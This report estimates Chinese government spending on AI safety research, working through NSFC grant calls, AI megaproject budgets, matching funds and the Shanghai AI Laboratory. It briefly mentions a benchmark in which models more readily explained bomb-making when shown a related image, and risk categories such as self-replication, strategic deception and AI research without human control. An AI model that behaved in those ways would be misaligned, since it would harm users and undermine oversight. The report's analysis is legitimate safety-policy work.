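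The NSFC planned to fund six projects at 500,000 yuan each (about $70,000), running for one year from 1 March 2024. Hong Kong Baptist University gave its staff the same amount and dates in a circular. The whole programme therefore came to 3 million yuan, or roughly $400,000, all of which would count as safety money under the English description. If each direction received one project, which the notice doesn't guarantee, alignment got 500,000 yuan, and alignment and evaluation together got 1 million.

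### Larger calls with a safety component

The NSFC's information sciences department announced a much bigger call on 15 November 2024, *“数据科学与人工智能前沿探索”专项项目申请指南* ("Frontier exploration in data science and AI"). The call had a direct-cost budget of 35 million yuan and listed 12 research directions, three of them under the heading "AI governance and safety".

All three mix narrow-scope and broad-scope work. One covers the security and privacy risks of AI agents, acting alone or in groups, and ways to measure them. Another, on the "intrinsic" safety of models, examines why models are fragile and what their neurons do, but also includes watermarks that protect the owner's copyright. The third covers safety alignment and red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses), along with fairness and the detection of AI-generated content.

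The NSFC also has a larger, longer-running plan whose name suggests safety research, the Major Research Program on Explainable and Generalizable Next-Generation AI Methods. It addresses deep learning's poor robustness and explainability and its dependence on data. Under its 2024 guide, *可解释、可通用的下一代人工智能方法重大研究计划2024年度项目指南*, the program offered small exploratory grants, called cultivation projects, in 11 directions. One direction, AI safety, covered privacy-preserving training, poisoned data, hidden backdoors, inputs designed to fool a model, and ways to rate the fairness and reliability of data and models.

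NSFC's *Guide to the 2025 Annual Projects for the Major Research Program* (2025) no longer has a direction devoted to safety. The 2026 guide doesn't have one either, and it no longer includes cultivation projects. Most of the 2026 money is for AI in science and engineering, including the design of fusion reactors and aircraft engines. The closest thing to safety is one of four tasks in a project on world models, which predict how a physical scene will develop. The task covers risk-limited planning and safe decisions, with robots among the test cases.

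| Call | Safety directions | Planned grants, in yuan | Total, in million yuan | Grant period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI, December 2023 | 1 or 2 of 6 | 6 at 500,000 | 3 | March 2024 to February 2025 |
| Explainable AI plan, 2024 | 1 of 11 for cultivation projects, none for larger ones | About 25 at up to 800,000; about 6 at 3 million | Up to 38 | 2025–2027; 2025–2028 |
| Data science and AI, November 2024 | 3 of 12 | 10–15 averaging 2–3 million | 35 | 2025–2026 |
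| Explainable AI plan, 2025 | None | About 15 at 400,000; 6 at 3 million; 3 at 8–12 million | 48–60 | 2026–2028; 2026–2029 for larger ones |
| Explainable AI plan, 2026 | None | About 5 at 2 million; 4 at 3–5 million | 22–30 | 2027–2029 |

### From a call to a yearly figure

An estimator first reads the call and decides which directions count, then has to find the awards. This is difficult because, in the special calls of 2023 and 2024, applicants chose their own project titles and named their direction at the start of the application text, which isn't public. The November 2024 call also let applicants cover only part of a direction, so a grant for "intrinsic" safety could go entirely to copyright watermarks or entirely to the study of neurons.

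Colvin and colleagues could copy the titles and direct funding of 2018 grants from the NSFC's award database. It is unclear whether the database still shows both for grants made since 2024. Missing amounts would have little effect on an estimate for the generative AI programme, because every project was to receive the same sum. They would matter more for the November 2024 call, for which the NSFC published only an average. If the titles were also missing, an estimator would have to collect announcements from universities, which choose what to announce and often leave out the amounts.

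These amounts are budgets, as they have not been matched to awards. A safety direction might even have received nothing. This is possible under the November 2024 call because 35 million yuan, at an average of no more than 3 million per project, would fund at least 12 projects, just enough for one per direction. The calculation below assumes that the NSFC divided each pool evenly among its directions.

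Overhead comes next. The November 2024 call and the explainable AI plan give direct costs only, while the December 2023 notice doesn't specify. The last step is to spread each grant over its life. For any one year, the sum over all calls is:

Safety spending = Σ P × s × (1 + r) × m / M

P is the pool of money, s the share for safety, and r the overhead as a fraction of direct costs. M is the length of the grants in months, and m is the number of those months that fall in the year.

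The safety share, s, of the generative AI programme is one sixth under the narrow scope (alignment only) and two sixths under the broad scope. For the November 2024 call, the broad share is three twelfths, or 8.75 million yuan. The narrow share is a matter of judgement. Counting half of each mixed direction gives about 4.4 million yuan, though nothing in the call supports exactly half.

For the 2024 round of the explainable AI plan, the estimate is 1.8 million yuan, one eleventh of the 20 million for cultivation projects. This amount counts only under the broad scope, because the research direction covers mainstream machine learning in general and mentions large models only briefly. It may be slightly too high, since each project could receive at most 800,000 yuan.

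Leaving out overhead, the broad sum for 2025 is:

(1.0 × 2/12) + (8.75 × 12/24) + (1.82 × 12/36) = 5.1 million yuan

The narrow sum is (0.5 × 2/12) + (4.375 × 12/24), or 2.3 million yuan. The same method gives the other years.

| Year | Narrow scope (million yuan) | Broad scope (million yuan) |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 2025 | 2.3 | 5.1 |
| 2026 | 2.2 | 5.0 |
| 2027 | 0 | 0.6 |

In dollars, the 2025 figures are about $315,000 and $715,000. They are the NSFC's provisional part of the documented floor, since a strict floor would require matching the calls to awards.

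The narrow figure depends almost entirely on how much of the money from the November 2024 call is judged to be narrow-scope. If none of it were, the 2025 figure would fall below 0.1 million yuan, and if all of it were, the figure would rise to 4.5 million. Overhead matters much less. A rate of 20 percent, assumed for illustration, raises the 2025 sums to 2.7 million and 6.1 million yuan, if the generative AI grants already include overhead.

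Spreading the grants over time makes a bigger difference. Counting each grant in full in the year it started would give 10.6 million yuan for 2025 under the broad scope, twice the figure above, and nothing for 2026. Funding from these calls does fall in 2027, because the November 2024 grants end in December 2026, but a new call would change the total.

These sums are tiny for the NSFC, which funded more than 52,000 projects with over 31.8 billion yuan in 2023, according to Xinhua figures in Ukranews' *China's science foundation funds $4.48 bl in research in 2023*. The broad figure for 2025 is about one six-thousandth of that. If AI still received the 1 percent of NSFC money that Colvin and colleagues found for 2018, safety's share of the AI money would be about 1.6 percent. That is probably too low, because the 1 percent covers many kinds of AI grants, while the safety figure covers only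 a few special calls. Applying the November 2024 call's one-quarter safety share to all NSFC grants on AI would be a far worse mistake, since ordinary grants have no such quota.

### Safety work funded under other names

Most NSFC money goes out through general competitions. The NSFC's application notice for 2026 lists 15 types of grant in the main round alone, and safety researchers can apply for many of them without a dedicated safety call. The City University of Macau reports two youth programme awards in *The first year of the National Natural Science Foundation*, one for making large models forget data while protecting privacy and the other for defences against AI image synthesis. Both fall within the broad scope, but a count based on safety calls misses them.

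Searching by subject code doesn't solve the problem. The general code for AI is F06. *Journal of Computer Research and Development* published an analysis of the 2024 grants under that code, *2024年国家自然科学基金人工智能学科项目受理与资助情况* ("Applications and funding in the AI discipline"), but it covers grant types, applicants' ages and host institutions, which help little with finding safety projects. Safety grants can also fall under F02, the code for computer science, and the November 2024 call accepted both codes.

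Talent grants are harder still to classify, because they support a promising scientist whose interests may change. They also come as lump sums. In 2023, applicants for youth and "distinguished" or "excellent" young scientist grants did not have to draw up a budget, according to *关于组织申报2023年度国家自然科学基金项目的通知*, a notice from Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics. So, unlike with the special calls, an estimator can't treat a youth grant's amount as direct costs.

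Some researchers do safety work with money meant for something else. Fu Jie, who studies interpretability at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, told Sixth Tone that he spent less than 30 percent of his time on safety, partly because he couldn't get enough funding for it. He said many researchers were self-motivated and volunteered their time. That work can't be identified from grant titles. Sixth Tone also reported Concordia AI's view that the state had yet to make a major investment in safety research.

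Only part of the money in the enterprise joint fund comes from the NSFC, because companies also contribute. The fund's key projects in the second batch of 2026 average about 2.6 million yuan in direct costs over four years. An earlier joint call with China Unicom, a state-owned telecoms company, offered the same amount per project. One of the call's 19 research directions was large models for speech synthesis, including value alignment and bias, according to *The State of AI Safety in China*.

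If that project also ran for four years, it would cost 650,000 yuan a year, slightly more than the explainable AI plan adds to the broad figure for 2025. The table leaves the project out because Unicom's contribution isn't public funding under the rule that excludes state-owned firms, and the split between the two funders is unknown.

Local governments and the NSFC both pay into the regional joint fund, so all of its money is public. An estimate could count this money twice, once as an NSFC grant and again in a city's science budget.

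A single large award could also change the total substantially. In 2025 the information sciences department published guides for ten major projects and planned to fund six, each with up to 15 million yuan in direct costs. One 15 million yuan award for AI safety would exceed the combined safety portions of all three calls over their full duration, which total 11.6 million yuan under the broad scope.

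### Projects that are about safety in name only

The opposite error, counting unrelated grants as safety research, is easier to make with a keyword search. In 2024 East China Normal University announced an NSFC grant whose title begins with "AI alignment computing" but continues with brand values, the development of smart products and brand strategy. The grant runs from 2025 to 2028, so a search for "alignment" (对齐) would add four years of marketing research to the safety total.

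The explainable AI plan could cause a much larger error of the same kind. The Chinese word in its name, 可解释, can also mean "interpretable", and interpretability falls within the narrow scope. But the 2025 guide uses the term for projects such as modelling chemical reactions. The most prominent applications in the NSFC's *Notice on the Release of the “Guide to the 2023 Annual Projects”* (2023) were already in medicine, biology, physics, materials science and mathematics. Counting the whole 2025 round because of its name would add 12.5 to 15.5 million yuan a year from 2026, about three times the broad figure for that year.

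Some of the plan's work on how deep learning operates could reasonably count as interpretability. One 2026 project studies why training sometimes becomes unstable in models with at least a billion parameters. The calculation excludes it because its stated purpose is to guide training and the design of new architectures, but others might include it.

Reading the project descriptions removes most of these false matches. The missing grants are a more serious problem because the NSFC makes tens of thousands of awards a year, so there could be many of them. The average NSFC project in 2023 received about 610,000 yuan. Spread over four years, 34 grants of that size would cost as much per year as all the broad-scope safety money visible in the calls for 2025.

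## Key Programs and the AI megaproject: safety topics inside larger budget lines

The Key Programs and the AI megaproject make much larger awards than the NSFC usually does. Colvin and colleagues found 1,216 projects worth 21.98 billion yuan in the 2018 round of the Key Programs, or about 18 million yuan each. This is roughly 30 times the average NSFC project of 2023. The megaproject's single total does not show what a safety task costs.

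The clearest example is the ministry's call for 2020, *科技创新2030—“新一代人工智能”重大项目2020年度项目申报指南*. The ministry planned to spend 560 million yuan of central government money (about $80 million) on 22 tasks. Task 2.1, "AI safety theory and verification platform" (人工智能安全理论及验证平台), covers ways to verify, test and defend deep-learning systems. The whole task fits the broad scope, but how much of it fits the narrow scope is arguable, because it concerns neural networks in general, not only general-purpose AI.

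Five theory tasks required no matching funds. For every yuan of central funding, recipients had to add at least one yuan for the single chip task and at least two yuan for the other 16 tasks, including the one on safety.

### Splitting 560 million yuan

An even split gives each of the 22 tasks 25.5 million yuan, or about $3.7 million. The split is purely an assumption, as is Colvin and colleagues' split of the 2018 call.

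The ministry set no minimum or maximum amount for any task, so strictly the safety task could have received almost nothing or almost everything. But it did limit the number of projects. Four of the five theory tasks could have up to four projects each and the fifth up to ten, while every other task was to have one or two. If all projects receive the same amount and every task gets at least one, the safety task would receive between 9.5 million and 48.7 million yuan. The lower figure assumes one safety project out of 59, with every other task at its maximum. The higher figure assumes two out of 23, with one project in every other task.

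The larger amount is less likely. Under the 2020 rules, the ministry funds two projects in a task only when the two best applications score about the same and take clearly different technical approaches. It then pays in two stages and reviews both projects after the first stage.

The ministry does not appear to have published any award amounts for 2020, so the nearest substitutes are awards from the Key Programs. At the 2018 average, one project would cost 18.1 million yuan and two would cost 36.2 million.

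Shanghai's science commission also publishes project budgets, because the city tops up some national grants. Its 2020 list, *2020年度第一批国家重要科技计划项目上海市地方匹配资金拟匹配项目公示清单*, gives the central budgets of 52 Key Program projects. Fifteen have project numbers in the YFB series, which includes smart cities, robots and chips. Those 15 budgets range from 9.0 to 31.4 million yuan and average 19.3 million.

| Method | Central money for the safety task (million yuan) |
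|---|---|
| Even split by task | 25.5 |
| Project limits in the call | 9.5–48.7 |
| One or two awards at the 2018 Key Program average | 18.1 or 36.2 |
| One or two awards within the Shanghai range | 9.0–62.7 |

The highest estimate is seven times the lowest, mostly because we don't know how many safety projects the ministry funded or how large they were relative to the rest. The theory projects were probably smaller than average, since each could involve at most two institutions, while a safety project could involve up to ten. The figure of 9.5 million yuan therefore looks too low.

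Projects under the 2020 call were to last three to five years, so the even split gives 5.1 to 8.5 million yuan a year. If the safety work began in 2021 and ran for five years, it would add 5.1 million yuan for 2025 and double the broad-scope sum from the NSFC calls. This amount still doesn't belong in the documented floor, because it is budgeted money and the even split is an assumption.

The ministry's calls for 2018, 2021 and 2022 had the same title apart from the year. The 2022 call allows a small test of the even split because the ministry budgeted one of its 16 tasks separately, setting aside 40 million yuan for up to eight projects led by young scientists. That is about 36 percent more than the 29.5 million yuan the task would have received if the 472 million yuan total had been split evenly.

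The error is probably larger for another 2022 task, a study of legislation for trustworthy AI. Dividing the remaining money evenly gives the study 28.8 million yuan, the same as a task to design and build an analogue AI chip. The study should cost far less than the chip, because its main outputs were to be legislative proposals, technical standards and reports. Over three to five years, 28.8 million yuan would be 5.8 to 9.6 million yuan a year, more than the broad-scope total from the NSFC calls for 2025.

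Some safety topics are listed within broader tasks, so a search of task titles misses them. No task title in the 2018 call mentions safety, but the task on new neural network models lists six topics, including one on neural network attacks and security and another on interpretability. Splitting the 870 million yuan evenly among the 16 tasks, and that task's share evenly among its six topics, gives these two topics 18 million yuan together. A different task, on keeping people in the loop, was partly meant to prevent AI systems from going out of control. Counting that entire task as safety research adds 54 million yuan.

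The call therefore contains zero, 18 or 73 million yuan for safety, depending on which tasks count as safety research. Colvin and colleagues classified the people-in-the-loop task under human-computer interaction, so their AI total would exclude its 54 million yuan.

### Who pays the matching funds

If the 560 million yuan of central money was split evenly across the 22 tasks, the 2020 safety task would have received 25.5 million and required at least 50.9 million in matching funds. The whole project would then cost at least 76.4 million yuan, three times the central contribution. Under the same assumption, central and matching funds for all 22 tasks would total at least 1.4 billion yuan.

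How much of this is public funding depends on who pays:

Public funding = C × (1 + k × g)

C is the central award, k is the matching funds per central yuan, and g is the part of the matching funds that comes from government budgets. The ministry publishes only a minimum for k and no figure for g.

| Who provides the 50.9 million yuan | Central government spending (million yuan) | All public funding (million yuan) |
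|---|---|---|
| Companies, including state-owned ones | 25.5 | 25.5 |
| Half companies, half a city government | 25.5 | 50.9 |
| A city or provincial government | 25.5 | 76.4 |
| A central state institute, from its own budget | 76.4 | 76.4 |

Colvin and colleagues left matching funds out of their totals because they couldn't calculate them. They note that recipients could contribute well above or below the minimum. They also argue that when the recipient is a central government body, or is funded mainly by the state, its contribution is government spending too.

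That could apply to many projects. Only 21.5 percent of the 2018 Key Program projects went to organisations whose names marked them as companies, and most of the other recipients were probably universities and state institutes. One project on Shanghai's list, about detecting public safety incidents, had a central budget of 23.1 million yuan and went to a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. Any money the institute added from its own budget would also be state money.

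On the other hand, the institution that wins an award doesn't have to pay the whole match itself. A university could lead a safety project and have a company supply most of the money. This seems likely when the minimum match is two to one, because few university laboratories could find 50 million yuan on their own. The public share of the match might then be close to zero, even though a public university won the award.

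If the university does pay the match, it may use its core funding. Anyone who adds the match to the award and separately adds the cost of the university's safety researchers would then count the same salaries twice.

Local governments also sponsor some Key Program projects, which further complicates the count. According to Colvin and colleagues, megaproject applicants generally need matching funds from local government departments. For the 52 Key Program projects on Shanghai's list, the city planned to contribute between 1.3 and 10 percent of the central budget. These percentages are low partly because the commission calculates the contribution only on central money that stays in Shanghai. It also warns that the figures are upper limits, not actual payments.

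With a 10 percent top-up, Shanghai would add about 2.5 million yuan to the 2020 safety task, a twentieth of the match that the two-to-one rule requires. The rest would have to come from companies, the recipients' own budgets or some other local fund.

Matching funds also widen the range from the previous calculation, and the call is consistent with both ends of the new range. If the safety task received 9.0 million yuan and companies paid the match, public funding was 9.0 million. If it received 62.7 million and government budgets paid the minimum match, public funding was 188 million, or 21 times as much.

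The required match has since risen. The megaproject programme office's 2026 call for a "first batch of public projects", *新一代人工智能国家科技重大专项2026年度第一批公开项目申报指南*, requires recipients to add at least four yuan for every yuan of central funding in all six tasks. A central award of 25.5 million yuan would mean a total project budget of at least 127 million. Comparing full project budgets over time could therefore show a large increase in safety spending even if the central government had spent no more.

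### Fewer published amounts since 2018

Colvin and colleagues found 2018 notices for 62 of 65 Key Programs, and these included the size of each award. By 2020 the ministry had dropped the amounts from at least some of its notices. Two lists from that year, *“主动健康和老龄化科技应对”重点专项2020年度拟立项项目公示清单* on healthy ageing and *国家重点研发计划“科技冬奥”重点专项2020年度指南项目立项公示建议清单* on technology for the Winter Olympics, give each project's number, title, lead institution and duration, but not its funding. Someone estimating safety spending could still count the safety projects in lists like these, but would have to guess how much each one cost.

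The ministry then restricted access to the calls, marking the 2022 call as visible only to registered users of its science management system. But a copy is public because it appeared on a Peking University website, with the university's watermark on each page.

For a while, local lists provided some of the missing amounts. Shanghai's science commission printed the central budget beside its own contribution in *国家重要科技计划项目上海市地方匹配资金2019年第一批匹配项目清单*, and did so again in 2020. Its March 2024 notice, *关于公布国家重要科技计划项目上海市地方匹配资金2024年第一批匹配项目的通知*, gives only the city's contributions, which total 49.2 million yuan for 230 projects.

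The city's contribution gives only a rough estimate of the central award. The first project on the 2024 list, software for processing minerals, received 342,100 yuan from Shanghai. If the city still paid an amount equal to between 1.3 and 10 percent of a project's central funding, the central award was between 3.4 and 26 million yuan.

| Megaproject call | Central total (million yuan) | Tasks | Even share per task (million yuan) | Minimum match per central yuan |
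|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 870 | 16 | 54.4 | 0, 1 or 2 |
| 2020 | 560 | 22 | 25.5 | 0, 1 or 2 |
| 2021 | 534 | 21 | 25.4 | 0, 2 or 4 |
| 2022 | 472 | 16 | 29.5 | 0 or 2 |
| 2026, first batch | Not published | 6 | Unknown | 4 |

The 2026 call no longer gives even a total budget. It describes each task's goals in more detail than the 2018 call did, and it gives the number of projects and a two-year duration. One of the six tasks is about safety and trustworthiness, with three projects in which teams compete on the same problem. Safety therefore accounts for 17 percent of the tasks but as little as 7 percent of the projects (three of at most 43), and neither share can be converted into a spending estimate without the total budget.

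Any estimate for the 2026 safety task therefore has to be based on older awards. If each of the three projects received 5 million yuan, the most a young scientist's project could get in 2022, the central government would pay 15 million. If each received the 2018 Key Program average, it would pay 54 million. Including the minimum matching funds, the projects' combined budget would be 75 million yuan in the first case and 271 million in the second.

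The task's title includes the word "alignment" (对齐), which here means making a model's output agree with scientific mechanisms. Most of the work deals with false claims and invented references in AI-assisted science, so the task belongs under the broad scope. The three teams must build their tools into a "safe and trustworthy service platform" for scientific discovery, but the call has no task for building the platform itself. Another body is presumably building it with money from outside the call.

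It is unclear whether the ministry or the programme office has published amounts for any awards made in 2025 or 2026. Without those amounts, the 2026 call does not raise the documented minimum, even though the state has committed to funding three safety projects.

Some calls may also never be made public. The word "public" in the 2026 title may hint at this, though it could simply mean that anyone eligible may compete. The third call for a separate national megaproject on cybersecurity, *国家网络空间安全国家科技重大专项第三批项目申报指南（公开类）*, is labelled "public category", which suggests that another category exists. Shanghai's commission states in a note under its 2020 list that the list leaves out classified projects.

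## Shanghai AI Laboratory: costing safety work inside a city-backed institute

Estimates based on grant calls leave out researchers whose institute pays them from its own budget. The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory probably employs many of them. It builds large AI models, tests models for dangerous behaviour and is at the forefront of China's technical safety research, according to the *Profile* published by MERICS, a German think tank that studies China. The Shanghai government funds the laboratory, but the city's main budget documents don't show the amount.

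Acting mayor Gong Zheng unveiled the laboratory at Shanghai's annual World AI Conference in July 2020. *Shanghai launches dedicated AI lab at WAIC* (He, 2020) reports that participants signed investment deals worth more than 30 billion yuan at the same ceremony. Those deals included investment funds and industrial projects, so the total can't be used to estimate the laboratory's budget. The first director, Tang Xiao'ou, had founded the computer vision company SenseTime. Zhou Bowen, who had worked at IBM and the online retailer JD.com, took over in mid-2024.

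MERICS classifies the laboratory as one of China's "New R&D Institutes", which usually combine government money with other income. It may also receive central funding. *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, a survey of Chinese bodies that do similar work to the US and UK AI safety institutes, notes that unofficial sources call Shanghai AI Laboratory a national laboratory, but could not confirm this.

Much of the laboratory's safety research up to 2024 consisted of benchmarks, which are sets of test questions with a scoring method. MM-SafetyBench measures how often models give harmful answers when a request comes with a related picture. It found that a model was more likely to explain how to make a bomb if the user included a photograph of one. Another benchmark, FLAMES, scores Chinese-language answers on fairness, safety, morality, data protection and legality, so it mixes narrow-scope and broad-scope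 work.

The laboratory's 2025 projects are more clearly narrow-scope, and some of them probably need much more computing. *Special Edition* (Concordia AI, 2025) describes a risk management framework that Concordia AI wrote with the laboratory. The framework sets warning levels and red lines for risks such as biological weapons, self-replication and strategic deception, and a companion report tests 18 models against them. The laboratory also announced SafeWork-R1, a reasoning model it had trained further for safety. Testing a model mainly takes staff time and a modest amount of computing, but training one can use many chips for weeks.

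Zhou argues that AI safety should advance in step with AI capabilities, a principle he calls the "45-degree law". The law concerns technical progress, so it doesn't imply that the laboratory spends half its money on safety.

### Looking for the laboratory in Shanghai's budgets

Shanghai planned to spend 38.06 billion yuan on science and technology in its city-level budget for 2026, 18 percent more than the year before, according to the finance bureau's *关于上海市2026年市级一般公共预算（草案）的说明*. This includes 13.64 billion yuan for basic research, an increase of 54 percent, or about 4.8 billion yuan. The bureau attributes the increase mainly to general research funding and to money for "national laboratories", a mathematics institute and other high-level institutions. The AI laboratory may be one of these institutions, but the bureau doesn't name it or give a figure for it.

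The city science commission's budget, *上海市2026年市级部门预算*, is more detailed. It totals 7.58 billion yuan and covers 27 units, including a city centre for brain science but not the AI laboratory. The commission describes three of the brain centre's projects, which cost 1.18 million, 3 million and 1 million yuan, and gives the percentage of spending planned for each quarter. It also lists 50,000 yuan for updating an exhibition about Shanghai's scientific achievements.

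The laboratory's absence from the list shows only that it isn't one of the commission's own units. The commission could still fund it through a larger item, such as the 1.66 billion yuan for "high-technology research". The budget tables don't list recipients for these items. They also mention 164 projects, worth 6.64 billion yuan in total, whose performance targets are in separate documents. A payment to the laboratory could be among these projects.

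Officials have praised the laboratory's safety work without saying how much it costs. At the 2025 World AI Conference, Huo Fupeng, who heads a centre at the central planning agency, cited the laboratory's 45-degree law as a leading example of safety thinking in China, but Concordia AI does not mention spending in its summary of the speech.

A district budget might also show rent or building subsidies, and procurement notices would give prices for chips or cloud services. Job advertisements would show salaries, but not how many people the laboratory employs. It is unclear how much of this the laboratory and the district publish, or whether the laboratory releases annual accounts.

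There is no official total for the laboratory's budget. LabIndex's *PJLab*, an anonymous web page, puts it at 5 to 8 billion yuan ($700 million to $1.1 billion) a year but gives no source. That range runs from two thirds of the science commission's entire 2026 budget to slightly more than all of it. The figure isn't impossible, because money for computing could come from elsewhere in the city's budget, but it is too poorly sourced to use in an estimate. Assuming 5 percent of the laboratory's budget went to safety, including it would add 250 to 400 million yuan to the total for China.

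Some city funding also carries the laboratory's name but does not pay for its staff. In April 2025 the science commission and the laboratory jointly invited organisations across Shanghai to apply for grants for basic research on large models, in *2025年上海市“通用人工智能大模型”基础研究专项指南（第一批）*. The first two research directions, robots that teach themselves new skills and models that improve themselves, offer up to two one-year grants each, at 500,000 yuan per grant. Neither is safety research, and self-improving models come close to a danger listed in the laboratory's own risk framework, AI that does AI research without human control.

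### Accounts from other institutes

At least one state-run AI institute publishes its own budget. The Shandong Artificial Intelligence Institute, which belongs to the provincial academy of sciences, issued *2023年山东省人工智能研究院单位预算* with 12 tables, including one for project spending and one for procurement. The institute's official duties cover AI theory and uses in medicine, transport, manufacturing and the marine economy, but not safety. An estimator could therefore learn the institute's total income without learning whether any of its researchers worked on safety.

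The same problem would remain if the Shanghai laboratory published accounts in the format the city's science commission uses. A project called "safety evaluation" might appear with its own budget, but the pay of the permanent staff who worked on it would be in the general wage bill.

Two larger AI institutes do some safety research and have known government funders. According to *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, the Beijing city government and the science ministry fund the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), while Shenzhen and Guangdong province back Peng Cheng Laboratory. It is unclear whether either of them, or Zhejiang Lab, a provincial institute in Hangzhou, publishes full accounts. Peng Cheng Laboratory has close links with the Chinese military, so it could withhold part of its spending as a state secret.

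Even a budget line labelled "safety" might not show how much is spent on AI safety research. BAAI's testing platform, FlagEval, has a category for "safety and values" that checks whether a model would help with cyberattacks or reveal private information. The category also checks for content that is "harmful to the national image" or slanders the Communist Party. If BAAI published the category's total cost, an estimator would still have to separate spending on tests for dangerous behaviour from spending on tests for political content.

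Provincial grants show the opposite problem, with a clear topic but no stated amount. Zhejiang's 2025 list, *2025年度浙江省自然科学基金拟资助项目清单*, includes a major project at Zhejiang University on visual tools for the safety alignment of general-purpose models. Its title alone places it in the narrow scope. The table names the project's leader and host university but lists no funding amounts.

### An estimate from staff and computing

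Without accounts, one can still ask what the laboratory's safety work would cost to run. A simple version is:

Yearly cost = (N × t × k) + C

N is the number of people who do safety research, t is the average share of their time they spend on it, and k is the yearly cost of one full-time researcher, including pay, social insurance and a share of office and administrative costs. C is the yearly cost of computing for safety projects.

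The laboratory's headcount is the hardest input to find. Author lists are a poor substitute because they include students and outside partners, and may leave out the engineers who keep the computers running. Concordia AI's staff, for example, contributed to both the risk framework and the technical report. The survey of Chinese safety bodies also mentions BeHonest, a test of whether models are honest. It has an author from the laboratory, but another group seems to have led the work.

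The headcounts, salaries and most other inputs below are therefore assumptions. The low value for the share of time spent on safety comes from Fu Jie, the Hong Kong researcher who said he spent less than 30 percent of his time on it. The high value for computing costs comes from a subsidy scheme in Yizhuang, a development zone in Beijing. According to *The Incentive Architecture Export Controls Cannot Reach* (Sun 2026), the zone refunds 30 percent of a company's computing costs, up to 20 million yuan a year. A company reaches that limit when it spends about 67 million yuan, so officials presumably expect some AI developers to spend that much. A laboratory's safety teams would normally need less.

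At the central values, staff cost 44.8 million yuan a year and computing 20 million, for a total of 64.8 million yuan (about $9 million). The last two columns show how the total changes when one input moves to its low or high value and the others stay at their central values.

| Input | Low | Central | High | Total with low value (million yuan) | Total with high value (million yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
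| People doing safety research | 40 | 80 | 160 | 42.4 | 109.6 |
| Share of their time | 30% | 70% | 100% | 39.2 | 84.0 |
| Cost per full-time researcher (million yuan) | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 48.0 | 104.0 |
| Computing (million yuan) | 5 | 20 | 67 | 49.8 | 111.8 |

Headcount affects the total most, changing it by 67 million yuan between its low and high values, compared with 62 million for computing, 56 million for the cost of a researcher and 45 million for time. This ranking depends on how wide the ranges are, so someone who knew the laboratory's salaries but not its computing bill would get a different one. But staff make up 69 percent of the central estimate, so a 10 percent error in headcount changes the total by about 7 percent, compared with 3 percent for the same error in computing.

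Computing could still become the largest cost if the laboratory trained a large model from scratch for a safety project. It doesn't appear to have done so for SafeWork-R1. Concordia AI describes that model's safety training as "post-training", which means adjusting an existing model and usually costs much less.

The total ranges from 11 million yuan ($1.5 million) with every input at its low value to 307 million ($43 million) with every input at its high value, a 28-fold difference. The city budget can't rule out either figure. The high one is only about 2 percent of Shanghai's spending on basic research, and the low one is barely larger than the 10 million yuan to which the budget rounds such items.

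These figures cover the broad scope. If half of the staff time and computing went to narrow-scope work, the central estimate for the narrow scope would be about 32 million yuan. The half is also an assumption, because tests like FLAMES are hard to divide between the two scopes and the same person may work on data protection one month and deception the next.

Some of the money may not come from the government either. The units under Shanghai's science commission expect to get 83 percent of their 2026 income from the government and most of the rest from their own activities. If the laboratory had the same mix, government money would cover about 54 million yuan of the central estimate. The comparison is rough because the commission's units include a science museum that sells tickets, while a model developer like the laboratory might earn more from companies.

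Despite these problems, the estimate suggests that institutes' own budgets matter more than the special grant calls. The central figure is about 13 times the 5.1 million yuan of broad-scope money in the NSFC calls for 2025, and even the lowest figure is twice that amount. Only quite low assumptions would reverse the comparison. For example, the total would be 4.4 million yuan if ten people spent 30 percent of their time on safety, at 800,000 yuan per full-time researcher, and computing cost 2 million yuan. That seems too small for an institution that tested 18 models and trained one of its own within about a year.

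None of this belongs in the documented floor, and it may overlap with the grant estimates if laboratory staff hold NSFC or megaproject awards.

### Support under other headings

A published total for the laboratory could also be too low, because a local government can help an institute without paying it directly. If the city supplied all the computing in the central estimate for free, the laboratory's accounts would show at most 44.8 million yuan for safety, and the other 20 million would be in another budget.

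Shanghai has several budget lines where such support could appear. The city planned to spend 2.57 billion yuan in 2026 on "data affairs", partly for digital infrastructure. Another 14.35 billion yuan goes to industry and information, which includes building very large computing and communications facilities. Most of this money is unrelated to the laboratory, and the budget doesn't show who will use the facilities.

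Talent subsidies are easier to see, at least for other institutes. The science commission separately budgets 150 million yuan for building up scientific talent. It also pays extra for some postdoctoral researchers through small projects. One research institute has 720,000 yuan for eight postdocs, and a software centre has about 270,000 yuan for at least three, which is up to roughly 90,000 yuan per postdoc. If the laboratory's researchers receive similar support for housing or training, an estimate based only on salaries would omit it.

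Buildings can come under yet another budget line. The commission's budget includes 20.8 million yuan for work on three properties of the Shanghai Academy of Sciences, one of which will house an electronics laboratory. Land may not appear as spending at all, because a district that leases a site to an institute below the market price loses income instead of making a payment.

Some of the laboratory's safety money could also come from Shanghai's matching funds for national projects, if the laboratory took part in the AI megaproject. The city budgeted 480 million yuan for major science projects in 2026, up from about 10 million the year before, mainly to add local money to central megaproject awards. The finance bureau doesn't break the sum down by subject.

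The staff-and-computing method avoids some of these problems because it prices what the researchers use, whoever pays for it. But an estimator can't then add a share of the city's spending on data centres or talent programmes.

### Computing vouchers

Computing vouchers are the most visible local AI subsidy, and they are large enough to distort any safety total that includes them. Cities issue them to cover part of what an organisation, usually a company, pays for computing. According to MERICS's *Artificial Intelligence*, support for a single organisation ranges from 1 to 10 million yuan a year depending on the place, and typically covers 10 to 30 percent of a purchase. Yizhuang has a higher limit.

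| Place | Voucher money | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Shenzhen | Nearly 200 million yuan in the first batch, March 2025 | Awards of up to 10 million yuan to about 40 firms |
| Yizhuang, Beijing | 100 million yuan a year | 30 percent of computing costs, or 40 percent with Chinese chips |
| Hangzhou | 250 million yuan a year | 20 percent of computing costs, or 30 percent with Chinese computing infrastructure |
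| Shanghai | 600 million yuan, announced July 2025 | Up to 30 percent of the cost of renting computing |

The figures for Shenzhen, Yizhuang and Hangzhou come from Sun, and the Shanghai figure comes from the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai to expand AI application by subsidizing computing power, LLMs, and more* (2025). Shanghai also announced 300 million yuan of vouchers for using AI models. Not all of these amounts are yearly, and most are budgets rather than payments.

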